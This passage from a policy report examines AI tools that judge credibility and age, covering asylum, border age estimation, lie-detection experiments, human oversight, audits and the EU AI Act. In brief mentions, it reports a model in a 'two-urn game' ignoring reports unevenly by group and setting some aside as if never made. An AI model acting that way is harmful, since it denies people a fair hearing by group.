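If the result contradicts the applicant's stated origin, a careful official would tell them and ask where they had lived and who brought them up. An official who took the result as proof that the applicant had lied about their origin might also doubt the rest of the account. The applicant would find the score hard to challenge because it doesn't show which features of their speech counted against them.

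*KI-Einsatz beim BAMF* (Mrkaja, 2025) describes the BAMF's dialect recognition and other digital tools as expensive, error-prone and seldom helpful.

### A photograph as evidence of age

Jean, an asylum seeker from central Africa, told Context, a news outlet of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, that he was 16 when he reached Britain. Border officials said he was 26 and too tall to be 16, and sent him to live with hundreds of adults.

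An officer who doubts an asylum seeker's claim to be a child is supposed to give them the benefit of the doubt. Under Home Office policy, officers may treat someone without documents as an adult only if two of them independently judge that the person's appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" an age significantly over 18. Otherwise the person goes to a local authority as a child while social workers assess their age further. Jha (2026) explains in *Classified Before Heard* that the applicant can't appeal against this first decision and can challenge it only through judicial review.

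The existing system makes serious mistakes about age. Jha cites an inspection that sampled 100 first decisions about age. Local authorities later assessed 29 people in the sample whom the Home Office had treated as adults, and found that 22 were children. Those 29 were probably among the more doubtful cases, so the error rate for all adult decisions may be lower. A coalition of charities counted at least 326 children wrongly treated as adults in the second half of 2025.

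The Home Office now wants to use software to help estimate people's ages. Facial age estimation software is trained on photographs of people whose ages are known, and estimates a new person's age from a photograph alone. The Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026), a guide published in May, says the department is testing the technology this year and hopes to use it at the border in 2027. Officers would consult it only when they doubted someone's stated age, and would still make the decision.

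#### How large are the errors?

According to the guide, even the best systems have an error of around 2.5 years between the ages of 16 and 18, and accuracy varies with ethnicity, skin tone, sex and place of birth. The guide gives no error rates for particular ethnic groups. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, has published more specific figures from a leaked Home Office test of seven algorithms and from US government tests of software by Cognitec, the company that won the contract.

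| Test | People photographed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, US border photographs | 16-year-olds | More than two-thirds classified as adults |
| Cognitec, US immigration office photographs | 16-year-olds | More than a third classified as adults |
| Cognitec, all four sets of photographs | 16-year-old West Africans | More than half classified as adults |
| Cognitec, all four sets of photographs | 16-year-old Eastern Europeans | Less than a quarter classified as adults |
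| Home Office, best of seven algorithms | Girls under 18 from sub-Saharan Africa | Average error of 4.6 years |

The two-thirds figure comes from the American data, although Jha attributes it to the leaked Home Office test. The leaked report doesn't make clear whether its best algorithm was Cognitec's, but it found that this algorithm's average error for sub-Saharan African males was double that for other groups, and that the algorithm tended to estimate 17-year-olds as over 18. In 2025, sub-Saharan Africans were the largest group among people whose age the Home Office questioned.

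The difference between the border and office photographs shows how much image quality matters. The Home Office tested mainly visa and residence permit photographs, but also pictures of about 500 people taken when they first met officials. These were routinely worse than later pictures of the same people. The testers couldn't tell whether poor lighting or the strain of the journey caused more of the errors.

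Cognitec replied that image quality often explains differences between groups, and that the differences in its own software are small compared with those in other software of similar accuracy. The Home Office said it has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to review the tests independently.

#### A higher threshold

The usual way to protect children from such errors is to set a "challenge age" above 18. If it is 24, the software classes people as adults only if it estimates that they are at least 24. Fewer children then end up among adults, but more adults end up among children, which creates risks for those children too.

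Lighthouse Reports found that raising the age threshold increased the relative gap between groups. At a threshold of 18, the software misclassified 16-year-olds from West Africa more than twice as often as those from Eastern Europe. At 24, it did so more than ten times as often. This ratio is misleading by itself because it can rise even when both groups' error rates fall. For example, if the error rate fell from 55% to 5% for West African children and from 24% to 0.5% for Eastern European children, the ratio would rise from about 2 to 10, yet 50 more of every 100 West African children would be classified correctly. Raising the threshold would be much better for them, although nearly all the remaining mistakes would affect their group.

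#### From an error to a credibility deficit

Of the tools discussed here, facial age estimation has the clearest evidence of unequal errors, but that evidence doesn't measure a credibility deficit. A child who says "I am 16" is giving testimony, but the software doesn't judge whether the child is honest. A deficit arises if officers believe the child less because of the estimate, and nobody can measure that at the British border until officers use the software there or in a realistic trial.

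The estimate could help some children. A system that was 4.6 years too high would put a 16-year-old at about 20 or 21, which might have made Jean's officers reconsider the age of 26. The same error would do the most harm to a child whom officers would otherwise have given the benefit of the doubt. Suppose two officers suspect that a girl from Eritrea is an adult but aren't sure. Under the policy, they should treat her as a child. If the software's estimate is then 21, they may feel sure enough to treat her as an adult, even though its errors for girls like her are large enough that a 16-year-old could get the same estimate.

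Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm* quotes Tim Cole, a medical statistician who sat on the Home Office's scientific committee on age assessment. The Home Office disbanded the committee days before announcing its plans for the software. Cole suspects it did so because the members would have been "quite damning", and says they weren't consulted.

A wrong decision about age can also affect how officials judge the rest of an asylum seeker's account. The UN refugee agency's guidelines call for a responsible adult at a child's interview and a more generous benefit of the doubt when officials assess the child's credibility. A girl the Home Office has classified as an adult loses both. If she gives a confused account of why she fled, the official will judge it by the standard for a grown woman, and may also have a file suggesting that she lied about her age.

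## Does a human reviewer restore a fair hearing?

The Home Office says that officers still make the decision when they use AI interview summaries, and that they will do so when they use AI age estimates in future. Institutions often answer criticism of their software this way. EU law also relies partly on human judgment, since the AI Act requires human oversight to protect people's fundamental rights. Human review can reliably protect honest speakers only if the reviewer can tell when the software is wrong, since overruling it at random would rescue some of them only by chance.

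### What people do with a lie detector's verdict

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, recruited 373 people online to act as judges. Each read ten accounts of an operation, a car accident or a missed deadline at work, half of which contained lies. A note gave a possible motive for lying, such as a bigger insurance payout.

With each account, participants saw a verdict from a supposed AI lie detector, which the researchers had made up. The verdict was marked on a slider from −50 (a lie) to +50 (the truth), where a position near zero meant that the AI was undecided. The researchers told one group that the detector was 89% accurate and the other that it was 54% accurate, and made its verdicts right about that often. Participants then gave their own judgement on an identical slider.

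People moved further from the accurate detector's verdict when it was more confident, the opposite of what the researchers expected. On a scale from 0 (a lie) to 100 (the truth), people rated the accounts that the AI called lies 19 points more truthful than the AI did, and the accounts it called true 5 points less truthful. The gaps were largest when the less accurate detector was very confident that an account was a lie.

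"Reject" is a strong word for this, because a confident accusation from the better detector did lower people's belief in the writer, though by less than the AI's score suggested. A very confident accusation put the AI's slider at about 5 out of 100. Judging by the reported gaps, people using the 89% detector then answered about 31 on average, which is still on the side of lying, compared with about 53 when the AI was only just leaning towards a lie. With the 54% detector, the corresponding answers were about 45 and 51. Part of the pattern also comes from how the gap is measured. Someone who ignored the AI and always answered 55 would be 10 points away from a weak accusation and 50 points away from a confident one.

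Discounting the good detector made people's judgements worse. Loconte and colleagues' measure of accuracy was in effect the chance that a random true account gets a higher rating than a random false one. Guessing would score 50%. The accurate detector scored 90% alone, but the people using it scored 76%. With the poor detector, people scored 57% and the detector 54%, a difference that chance could explain. These scores don't separate mistakes about honest writers from mistakes about liars. Since people mostly shifted the detector's accusations towards belief, many of the extra mistakes were presumably lies they believed.

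Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overrate their ability to spot lies, and participants who thought they could beat the AI did deviate from its judgments more. People may also presume honesty and want a better reason than a score before calling someone a liar.

### An earlier study with more accusations

von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, tested a real algorithm. In their experiment, 2,040 people each judged one written statement about somebody's weekend plans, knowing that half of all the statements were lies. They earned a bonus for a correct judgement, and an accusation could cost the author money. Some judges had no algorithm, some automatically saw its verdict of "true" or "false", and some could buy the verdict for five pence.

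The last two columns of the table are calculated from the study's accusation and accuracy rates.

| Who judged | Authors accused | Honest authors disbelieved | Liars caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without the algorithm | 19% | 23% | 16% |
| People automatically shown its verdict | 30% | 24% | 37% |
| People who could buy its verdict | 32% | 31% | 33% |
| The algorithm alone | 64% | 47% | 81% |

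Adding a person halved the wrongful disbelief rate compared with the algorithm alone (second row), but this supports the institutions less than it first appears, because the people showed little sign of recognising which accusations were false. They agreed with 40% of the algorithm's "lie" verdicts and accused the author in 13% of the cases it labelled "true". If they had applied those rates at random, they would have disbelieved about 26% of honest authors, close to the 24% they actually disbelieved.

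Honest writers benefited mainly from people's general reluctance to accuse others of lying. Honest people can't count on that reluctance when staff are looking for fraud, as the police officers who read VeriPol's test reports were.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The studies by Loconte and colleagues and by von Schenk and colleagues conflict less than their titles suggest. Loconte and colleagues measured how far people's judgments departed from the AI's verdict. Because every participant saw a verdict, their study can't show whether the detector made people more suspicious than they would otherwise have been. Von Schenk and colleagues included a group without AI, and that group accused fewer people of lying. People can become more willing to accuse after seeing a verdict and still rely on it less than its accuracy would justify. In both studies, people who were shown verdicts without requesting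 them accepted "true" more readily than "lie".

About a third of the people offered the algorithm's verdict bought it, and 85% of these buyers agreed when it classified a statement as a lie. If half the statements they read were true, the buyers disbelieved about half of the honest authors, slightly more than the algorithm alone misclassified.

People who pay for advice may follow it because paying commits them to using it, or because they would have followed it anyway. The figures fit the second explanation. Suppose 30% of people would ask for the verdict and accuse 60% of the time, while the other 70% would ignore it and accuse 20% of the time. The overall rate would then be 32%, close to the 30% that von Schenk and colleagues found when everyone saw the verdict. The people who asked weren't clearly more suspicious than the rest. When the researchers turned down their requests, the people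 who had asked accused 28% of authors, compared with 21% among those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. But those who asked did tend to believe that the algorithm was better than people at the task.

What reviewers know about the detector may also matter. Von Schenk's participants knew that the algorithm did better than people on average, but *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) points out that they didn't know its accuracy was only 67%. Loconte and colleagues think that showing people a detector's accuracy and confidence discourages them from blindly following its accusations. That is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in the statements, the payments and the form of the answer, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of this information.

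### Professionals and wrong advice

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead professionals as well as people recruited online, though experience helps. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

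The evidence on public officials is mixed. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reports that police have followed incorrect advice even when their task was to oversee the algorithm and nothing obliged them to follow it. American judges regularly depart from algorithmic advice, but typically for the worse. By contrast, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that workers who screen calls about suspected child abuse were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Von Schenk's participants hardly managed this kind of selective correction. The call screeners may have done better because they had other information about the case to compare with the score.

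### Does it matter who is being judged?

An unprejudiced reviewer could still treat groups unequally by following a biased system. A prejudiced reviewer might follow the system mainly when it confirms a stereotype. If that led the reviewer to disbelieve someone, it would satisfy Fricker's original condition.

There is good evidence that biased AI recommendations can bias human decisions. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline and asked whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers randomly varied the race and religion of the man in crisis. Without AI, neither race nor religion affected participants' decisions. When a biased model recommended calling the police more often for Black and Muslim men,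 clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for Black men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for men described as Muslim as for those whose religion wasn't mentioned.

Other participants saw only a flag for "risk of violence", without a recommendation. Clinicians didn't follow the biased model's flags, and the racial gap was no longer statistically significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gap as large as before. Adam and colleagues also stated race and religion outright, which may have made participants more careful, so people who showed no bias without AI might still show it when the cues are subtler.

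In hiring experiments, people also adopted the AI's bias. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose three of five job candidates. Without AI, they favoured white and non-white candidates about equally often. For high-status jobs, when the AI recommended every candidate from one group and none from the other, people favoured the recommended group about 90% of the time. When the AI's bias was closer to that of real language models, people's choices matched it almost exactly. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Even people who called the AI's advice poor shifted towards it in some conditions, so the doubts some Home Office caseworkers expressed about their summaries may not have protected applicants.

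People can pass on a machine's bias even if they often ignore the machine. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested 1,411 professionals in recruitment and banking in Italy and Germany. One AI system favoured men and Germans, while the other ignored gender and nationality. The professionals followed both systems about equally, and not very closely. Those without AI favoured women, but those with the biased system favoured men, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

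The evidence for selective trust is weaker. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making* (2021) reports an experiment in which members of the public followed an algorithm's advice more when it matched a group stereotype. They didn't find this effect in a later experiment with 1,345 civil servants, run shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, but the civil servants may also have differed from the public in other ways. Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals' own preferences affected their choices equally with and without AI, so their biases persisted alongside the machine's, but the machine didn't strengthen them.

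A small experiment suggests that reviewers can sometimes be steered away from bias. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 non-experts made parole decisions. These participants showed less racial and gender bias when the AI's advice came with a display of its possible ethnic bias than when they decided alone. But the researchers had balanced the advice across groups and generated the display's bias figures at random. Adding the display improved fairness only marginally, so most of the improvement may have come from the balanced advice.

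None of these experiments both showed people a lie detector's verdict and varied the speaker's group. They measured hiring, parole and emergency decisions, so they give reason to expect that human reviewers would disbelieve some groups more than others, but they didn't measure whether this happens.

### What a reviewer needs to correct an error

#### Access to the original testimony

A caseworker who sees only a summary can't restore an explanation it left out. The case for giving reviewers the original account rests mainly on this logic, because none of the experiments above varied whether reviewers could read it. Some indirect evidence supports giving them access. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to an AI output when it is harder to check. In a trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*,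 doctors received a chatbot's assessment before a consultation, and their notes showed no detectable sign of copying it. Being able to question the patient may have helped, but the comparison of notes doesn't show whether the doctors corrected the chatbot's mistakes.

A reviewer needs access to the person's full account and something to compare it with, such as Williams's employment records. Participants in both lie-detection experiments read the statements in full and still had trouble telling who was honest.

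#### Time and authority to disagree

There is stronger evidence that effort affects whether people correct an AI than that time pressure does. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes the research on time pressure as inconclusive, and the effect of time pressure may depend on the task. Wilson's participants had four minutes for five résumés, but no group had longer, so the study can't show whether haste caused their deference.

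Authority matters because an official may see an error and still not act on it. In interviews after Gaudeul's experiment, professionals said they represented their employer's perspective and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. Doctors who fear investigation for overprescribing have a similar reason to go along with an opioid score they distrust. But needing approval doesn't always prevent people from overriding a score, as the call screeners show. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also cites research in which making people accountable for their decisions reduced automation bias. Accountability presumably works only if people have to answer for wrongly following the software as well as wrongly overruling it.

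#### Feedback on past errors

The professionals in Gaudeul's interviews complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right. Only 13 people took part in that stage, but many offices likewise seldom find out whether the claimants they refused were honest. Seeing the software get easy cases right can then lead reviewers to trust it in hard ones without good reason. Dratsch's radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, although the experiment didn't test whether a different start would have made them more careful.

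Feedback has to cover both kinds of mistake, or it may only make reviewers more suspicious of the software in general. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy West Point switched to a wrong AI answer less often than members of the public did (3.9% against 9.0%), but they were no more likely to accept correct advice. The study didn't test feedback. A direct test would be to tell some reviewers which honest people they had disbelieved, tell others nothing, and see which group made fewer such mistakes in new cases.

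## Which changes to design and procedure give people a fairer hearing?

Telling reviewers which honest people they disbelieved would be a way to improve the hearer, which is also the aim of Fricker's own remedy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a hearer with the virtue of testimonial justice notices how their own social identity and the speaker's may be affecting their judgement, then adjusts the credibility they give the speaker to remove the influence of prejudice. This usually takes deliberate effort, but it can also happen through familiarity, as when someone who distrusts an accent stops noticing it after making a friend who has it. Fricker doesn't expect anyone to acquire the virtue completely.

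Prejudice is hard to correct because prejudiced judgements feel accurate to the person making them. Even someone who suspects a prejudice has to guess how much to correct for it. Sherman argues in *There's No Justice* that pursuing a virtue is not the solution to epistemic injustice. Anderson still wants individuals to be virtuous, but she also wants just institutions, because individual effort can't control the cumulative effect of millions of separate exchanges. Her main proposal is integration, with people from different groups working and inquiring together rather than judging each other from a distance. Christman quotes her view that structural reforms can "enable individual virtue to work". He adds that the reforms also depend on individual virtue, since affirmative action in the United States worked less well where white people didn't accept its purpose.

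Fricker's remedy doesn't transfer directly to software, which can't notice its own prejudices. The nearest equivalent is an instruction to disregard identity, and in the two-urn game that instruction made a model ignore more people from every group. But an office can run the same statement through a system a thousand times and measure the bias, so it doesn't have to guess how much to correct. Anderson's remedy transfers more easily. Members of the affected groups could label the training data and help decide what counts as an error, and the office could change what has to happen before it refuses a claim.

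### Hiding identity or rewriting dialect

If a model reacts to a word such as "Black", the office can delete it before the model reads the statement. The two-urn game gives some reason to expect this to work. GPT-5.6 Luna ignored reporters with no description only slightly more often than those described as white, so removing the descriptions would presumably have closed the gap.

Deleting names and labels leaves the speaker's dialect, which models also react to. An office could have software rewrite every statement in standard English before it is judged, but the evidence for doing this is mixed. When professionals edited non-native writers' English, some AI-writing detectors became less likely to wrongly flag it as AI-generated, but others became more likely to.

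Rewriting can also change what the speaker claims. In African American English, "he be waiting outside my door" means he often waits there, while "he waiting outside my door" means he is there now. A tool that turns both into "he is waiting outside my door" loses the repetition that a stalking complaint depends on. If the speaker later says he wasn't there that evening, the file will contain a contradiction that the tool introduced. The official should therefore keep the original and treat the rewritten version as a translation that may be wrong.

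Sometimes identity is part of the claim. An asylum office can't hide the religion of a man who fled because of it, and a moderator who doesn't know that the author belongs to the targeted group can't recognise a reclaimed slur. Hiding identity from everyone also prevents auditors from checking for differences between groups, as happened when VeriPol's training text was anonymised. It would be better to hide identity from the judging system but keep it for the auditor.

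### Adjusting scores or cut-offs by group

Suppose a truth classifier scores each claimant's untruthfulness from 0 to 100, and the halting phrasing of interpreted speech raises the scores. There are 1,000 claimants with an interpreter and 1,000 without, and 900 in each group are honest.

| Group and cut-off | Honest people flagged | Liars flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
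| No interpreter, 60 | 90 | 80 | 47% |
| Interpreter, 60 | 270 | 85 | 24% |
| Interpreter, 70 | 90 | 70 | 44% |

Raising the cut-off to 70 for people with an interpreter spares 180 honest claimants an investigation but misses 15 more liars. The objection is that this treats people unequally, because if two people score 65, the office investigates only the one who speaks without an interpreter.

The reply is that a score of 65 is weaker evidence against an interpreter user than against anyone else. With a single cut-off, the flags the office acts on are right 24% of the time for interpreter users and about twice as often for everyone else. Correcting for this is like subtracting two kilos from the reading on a scale that reads two kilos too heavy. That reply seems right where the gap comes from measurement error, but it doesn't justify closing every gap. If two groups lie at different rates,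 a classifier that wrongly flags some honest people can't equalise all three of the wrongful disbelief rate, the share of flags that are correct and the share of liars caught. The office then has to choose which of these to equalise.

Group cut-offs also have practical problems. They may be illegal. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991, for example, bars employers from adjusting test scores or cut-offs by race. A cut-off based on a group average will also be wrong for some individuals. If people with interpreters are judged more leniently, a fluent speaker who has an interpreter gets leniency she doesn't need, while a native speaker who stutters gets none. And if border officials applied a more lenient age threshold to one nationality, people would have a reason to claim that nationality. Developers can avoid all these problems by removing the feature that causes the error, such as hesitation,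 if they can identify it.

Recent tests of group correction in credibility judgements are lacking. The closest is the small parole experiment in which Daish and colleagues balanced the AI's advice across groups.

### Checking the claim instead of the speaker

An official can test a claim by asking what else would be true if it were true, and who could check. For Trevis Williams, the things to check were his employment records and the location of his phone. Checking such details can settle a case that studying the speaker's manner would not, because innocent people can often supply a true detail that guilty people can't.

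Checking a claim against other evidence is different from scoring the speaker. In Markowitz and Levine's 2026 lie-detection study, models that were told to look for checkable details disbelieved most honest speakers. They judged whether an account sounded checkable, and nobody checked it. By contrast, the child-abuse call screeners who overruled wrong risk scores had other information about the family. In the two-urn game, the racial gap closed once the model learned whether each report had been true.

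Software could gather much of the evidence. An AI agent could find the bus timetable or the record of a hospital admission that a claimant mentions and show the official the source, without judging the claim. The main drawback is the staff time that checking takes. If a benefits office flags 670 people and spends half an hour checking each, it needs 335 hours, or about nine weeks of one caseworker's time. That seems modest compared with the harm of wrongly stopping several hundred people's benefits.

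Some claims can't be checked. No record can confirm that someone is in pain, and an asylum office can't ask the police who tortured an applicant to confirm it. Checking can also be intrusive, as when an office searches an applicant's phone to confirm their route. And if officials treat a missing record as proof that a claim is false, people with fewer records will lose more often. The office should search for records itself wherever it has better access than the claimant, and write down what it looked for as well as what it found.

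### Letting the system abstain

A system can pass uncertain cases to a person instead of judging them itself. A proper abstention stops the process until somebody has considered the claim, whereas Luna, in the two-urn game, set a report aside and carried on as if nobody had made it.

Abstention can hide a gap between groups. Suppose 1,000 honest people in each of two groups make a claim. The system abstains on 10% of group A and 40% of group B, and wrongly disbelieves 5% of the rest in both. An audit of the system's verdicts finds perfect equality. But if the human reviewers wrongly disbelieve 25% of the honest people they see, the totals are quite different:

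- Group A: 45 disbelieved by the system and 25 by reviewers, or 7% of the group.
- Group B: 30 disbelieved by the system and 100 by reviewers, or 13% of the group.

If the reviewers wrongly disbelieve only 2%, group B does slightly better than group A, though many more people in group B have to wait. So an office needs to record whom the system abstains on, how long they wait and what happens to them afterwards. Abstentions were uneven in the two-urn game, so this worry is not only theoretical.

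Reviewers may also treat a referral as a sign of suspicion, reasoning that the system couldn't clear the person. An office could guard against this by mixing in some cases that were easy for the system and not telling reviewers which are which. No experiment discussed so far has tested this approach.

### Auditing against verified outcomes

An office can reinvestigate a random sample of claims, including accepted ones, to estimate how often it wrongly disbelieves people in different groups. Picinali (2025), in *Epistemic Injustice in the Criminal Trial*, discusses Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez's argument that nobody can establish an individual case of testimonial injustice, because that would require proving a prejudice, a credibility deficit and a causal link between them. Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez accept that studies can show that people believe one group less than another on average. If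 they are right, such audits are especially important because they can provide evidence that no individual complainant could.

The sample has to be large enough. For a test with the conventional 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of honest people needed in each group is roughly:

*n* = 7.84 × [*w*₁(1 − *w*₁) + *w*₂(1 − *w*₂)] / (*w*₁ − *w*₂)²

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the two groups' wrongful disbelief rates. An auditor needs about 60 honest people per group to detect a gap between 10% and 30%, and about 680 to detect a gap between 10% and 15%. If four claims in five are honest, finding 680 honest people means reinvestigating around 850 claims per group. At three hours per claim, the two groups would take about 5,100 hours, or roughly a year's work for three people. A national benefits agency can afford this, but a school that uses an AI-writing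 detector can't, so the detector's maker or a public body would have to run the audit.

Michigan's review of its automated fraud findings shows how much reinvestigation can reveal, but it covered only people the system had accused and didn't compare groups. In 2026, the Home Office checked its software-generated asylum summaries against transcripts. This is a useful test of the summaries, but it doesn't establish whether officials disbelieved honest applicants.

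An audit fails if the officers who made the original decisions check them by rereading the file. It also goes out of date when a supplier replaces the model. An audit result doesn't help Leila unless the office acts on it, because she can't tell from a rate of 15% whether she is one of the people the office wrongly disbelieved. An office that finds a large gap should reopen the refusals in which the tool played a part.

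### Showing people the record before the decision

The asylum seeker who explained that her two dates came from a change of calendar could correct a summary that left this out, but only if someone showed her the summary. A fair procedure would give people the summary, any flag or score, and the statements that seem to conflict, and let them answer before anyone decides their case. Their answer should stay attached to the entry it corrects so the next reader sees both.

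Showing everyone their record before a decision can help people who wouldn't appeal afterwards, including those who lack the confidence or legal help to complain. Most people don't appeal. If only one in ten wrongly treated people does, then even if every appeal succeeds, the error stands for the other nine. Online platforms often reverse decisions on appeal, which suggests that a second look often changes the result, though people who appeal aren't a random sample. None of the studies discussed so far has randomly chosen which claimants see their record in advance and compared how often each group is wrongly disbelieved. This would be one of the easier experiments to run.

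Letting people respond to an apparent contradiction requires translation, extra time and help for those who read poorly. Liars will also use the opportunity to repair their stories. An explanation given after seeing the contradiction is therefore weaker evidence than one volunteered in the interview, but it may still be checkable. For example, if someone explains that two dates come from different calendars, anyone can work out whether they match.

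A right to correct the record can also harm people who don't use it. English law lets a court count it against defendants if they rely at trial on a fact that they unreasonably failed to mention to the police. Owusu-Bempah (2024), in *Understanding and Preventing Testimonial Injustice in Criminal Proceedings*, points out that judges shouldn't tell jurors about possible innocent reasons for the silence, such as distrust of the police, unless there is evidence for them. An office could easily hold it against someone that she didn't correct a summary, assuming that she saw it and had no objection. If she had misread the summary in her third language, or never received it, she would then be worse off for having had the right to correct it.

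### Keeping credibility judgements out of software

The case against automating these judgements at all is strongest for truth classifiers. Decades of research have found no dependable sign of lying in a person's face, voice or wording. In the 2026 tests, how likely an honest speaker was to be disbelieved depended heavily on one paragraph in the prompt. A bad theory of lying can affect every applicant when a model applies it, rather than only those at one official's office.

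The standard reply is that human judges are biased too, and the evidence supports it. The two officers who read VeriPol's test reports wrongly disbelieved far more of the true ones than the software did. Owusu-Bempah finds limits in every remedy proposed for biased human judges. Only 1% of judges in England and Wales were Black in 2023. More diversity would help, but it wouldn't guarantee a given defendant a judge who understands them. Judges who must give reasons can hide a bias behind acceptable ones. Tests for implicit bias may falsely reassure people that they have only the biases the test reveals. Warnings to jurors work only if the judge understands the problem and the jurors follow the advice.

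But the reply shows only that human judgement needs improving. It would justify using a truth classifier if the classifier wrongly flagged fewer honest people as lying than the officials who would otherwise decide, both where those officials work and for each group of applicants. VeriPol's laboratory figures don't establish that, because the labels came from another officer's judgement and the tool behaved differently in use.

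Campaigners against the use of rap lyrics in British trials have proposed a rule that would suit credibility scores quite well. As Owusu-Bempah describes it, courts would presume that creative expression is inadmissible. Prosecutors could overcome the presumption by proving, among other things, that the lyrics are literal, refer to the specific facts of the crime, and concern an issue that other evidence can't settle. A similar presumption against credibility scores would put the burden of proof on the office that wants to use one. The office could still use software for transcripts, translation and searches.

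Such a rule would lengthen queues if the scores do save time. It would fail if offices bought a tool that made the same judgement under another name, such as one that lists "inconsistencies" for the official to consider.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes lie detectors at borders and in police stations as high-risk rather than banning them. Public authorities may use them where other law allows, if they and the suppliers meet certain duties. *Annex III* lists the high-risk uses. Point 6 covers polygraphs "or similar tools" in law enforcement, as well as systems that evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal cases. Point 7 covers polygraph-like tools in migration, asylum and border control, and systems that help officials examine asylum, visa and residence applications, including the reliability of the evidence. Other points cover decisions about public benefits,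 the ranking of emergency calls, and the triage of emergency patients. Content moderation isn't on the list. A private insurer that scores the wording of a burglary claim also seems to fall outside it, because the insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May, are meant to show where the boundaries lie. The European Commission's examples for migration and asylum include these:

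| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| A "credibility indicator" for a border officer during an interview | Transcription or translation of the interview |
| A signal about whether an asylum seeker's story is plausible | A neutral summary of the interview |
| A tool that picks out discrepancies relevant to credibility | A tool that highlights word-for-word differences without assessing them |
| Speech analysis that suggests a country of origin | A chatbot that answers applicants' questions about forms |

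The European Commission treats police use of AI to analyse micro-expressions during questioning, or to score witnesses or informants, as high-risk. A tool that transcribes police interviews and flags changes in tone can fall outside the polygraph category if it draws no conclusion about truthfulness, although it may count as emotion recognition.

These boundaries leave most filters with few duties. A summary loses its exemption if the system adds things the applicant didn't say, assesses credibility, or links the statements to the legal rules. The example doesn't mention omissions. A lawyer could argue that a summary that omits the applicant's explanation isn't neutral, but someone would first have to notice the omission. Word-for-word comparison carries a similar risk, since an officer who sees two highlighted dates may draw a conclusion about credibility that the tool didn't state.

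Under the European Union's AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems must look for bias in their data and take measures against it. The people who oversee the system must be able to disregard its output, and authorities must tell people when such a system helps to decide their case. Under the amended *Article 113*, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. A transitional rule gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply.

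The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which introduced the delay, also lets suppliers and users of AI systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity when that is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This permission helps auditors before the delayed rules apply, and it removes a common excuse for not comparing groups. But it expressly does not oblige the offices that use the systems to check for bias.

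#### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an office bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The office must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if an official made the final decision. National or EU law can restrict the right.

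BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. An answer such as "the system contributed to the assessment of your statement" wouldn't do that. Leila would need to know that the score was high, what it measured and how much it counted. But even a good explanation comes after the refusal, and an applicant whose trouble began with an exempt summary has no right to an explanation under Article 86.

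It is unclear whether people can use the right in Article 86 yet. The postponement covers three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in the ninth, so on a plain reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the section that defines them is one of the three postponed. An office could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027.

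### Platforms and personal data

Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms must give users reasons for moderation decisions and disclose whether they used automated means (Article 17). Users have at least six months to complain free of charge, and platforms can't decide those complaints by automated means alone (Article 20). Users can also go to an independent dispute body (Article 21). The largest platforms must report the accuracy and error rates of their automated moderation for each official EU language (Article 42). This is a partial audit by group, but it wouldn't reveal that a classifier misreads one dialect of a language.

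Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, unless a contract requires it, a law authorises it or they have explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, they can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Having a clerk approve every score doesn't necessarily exempt an office from this rule. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a credibility score that officials almost always follow might also count as an automated decision.

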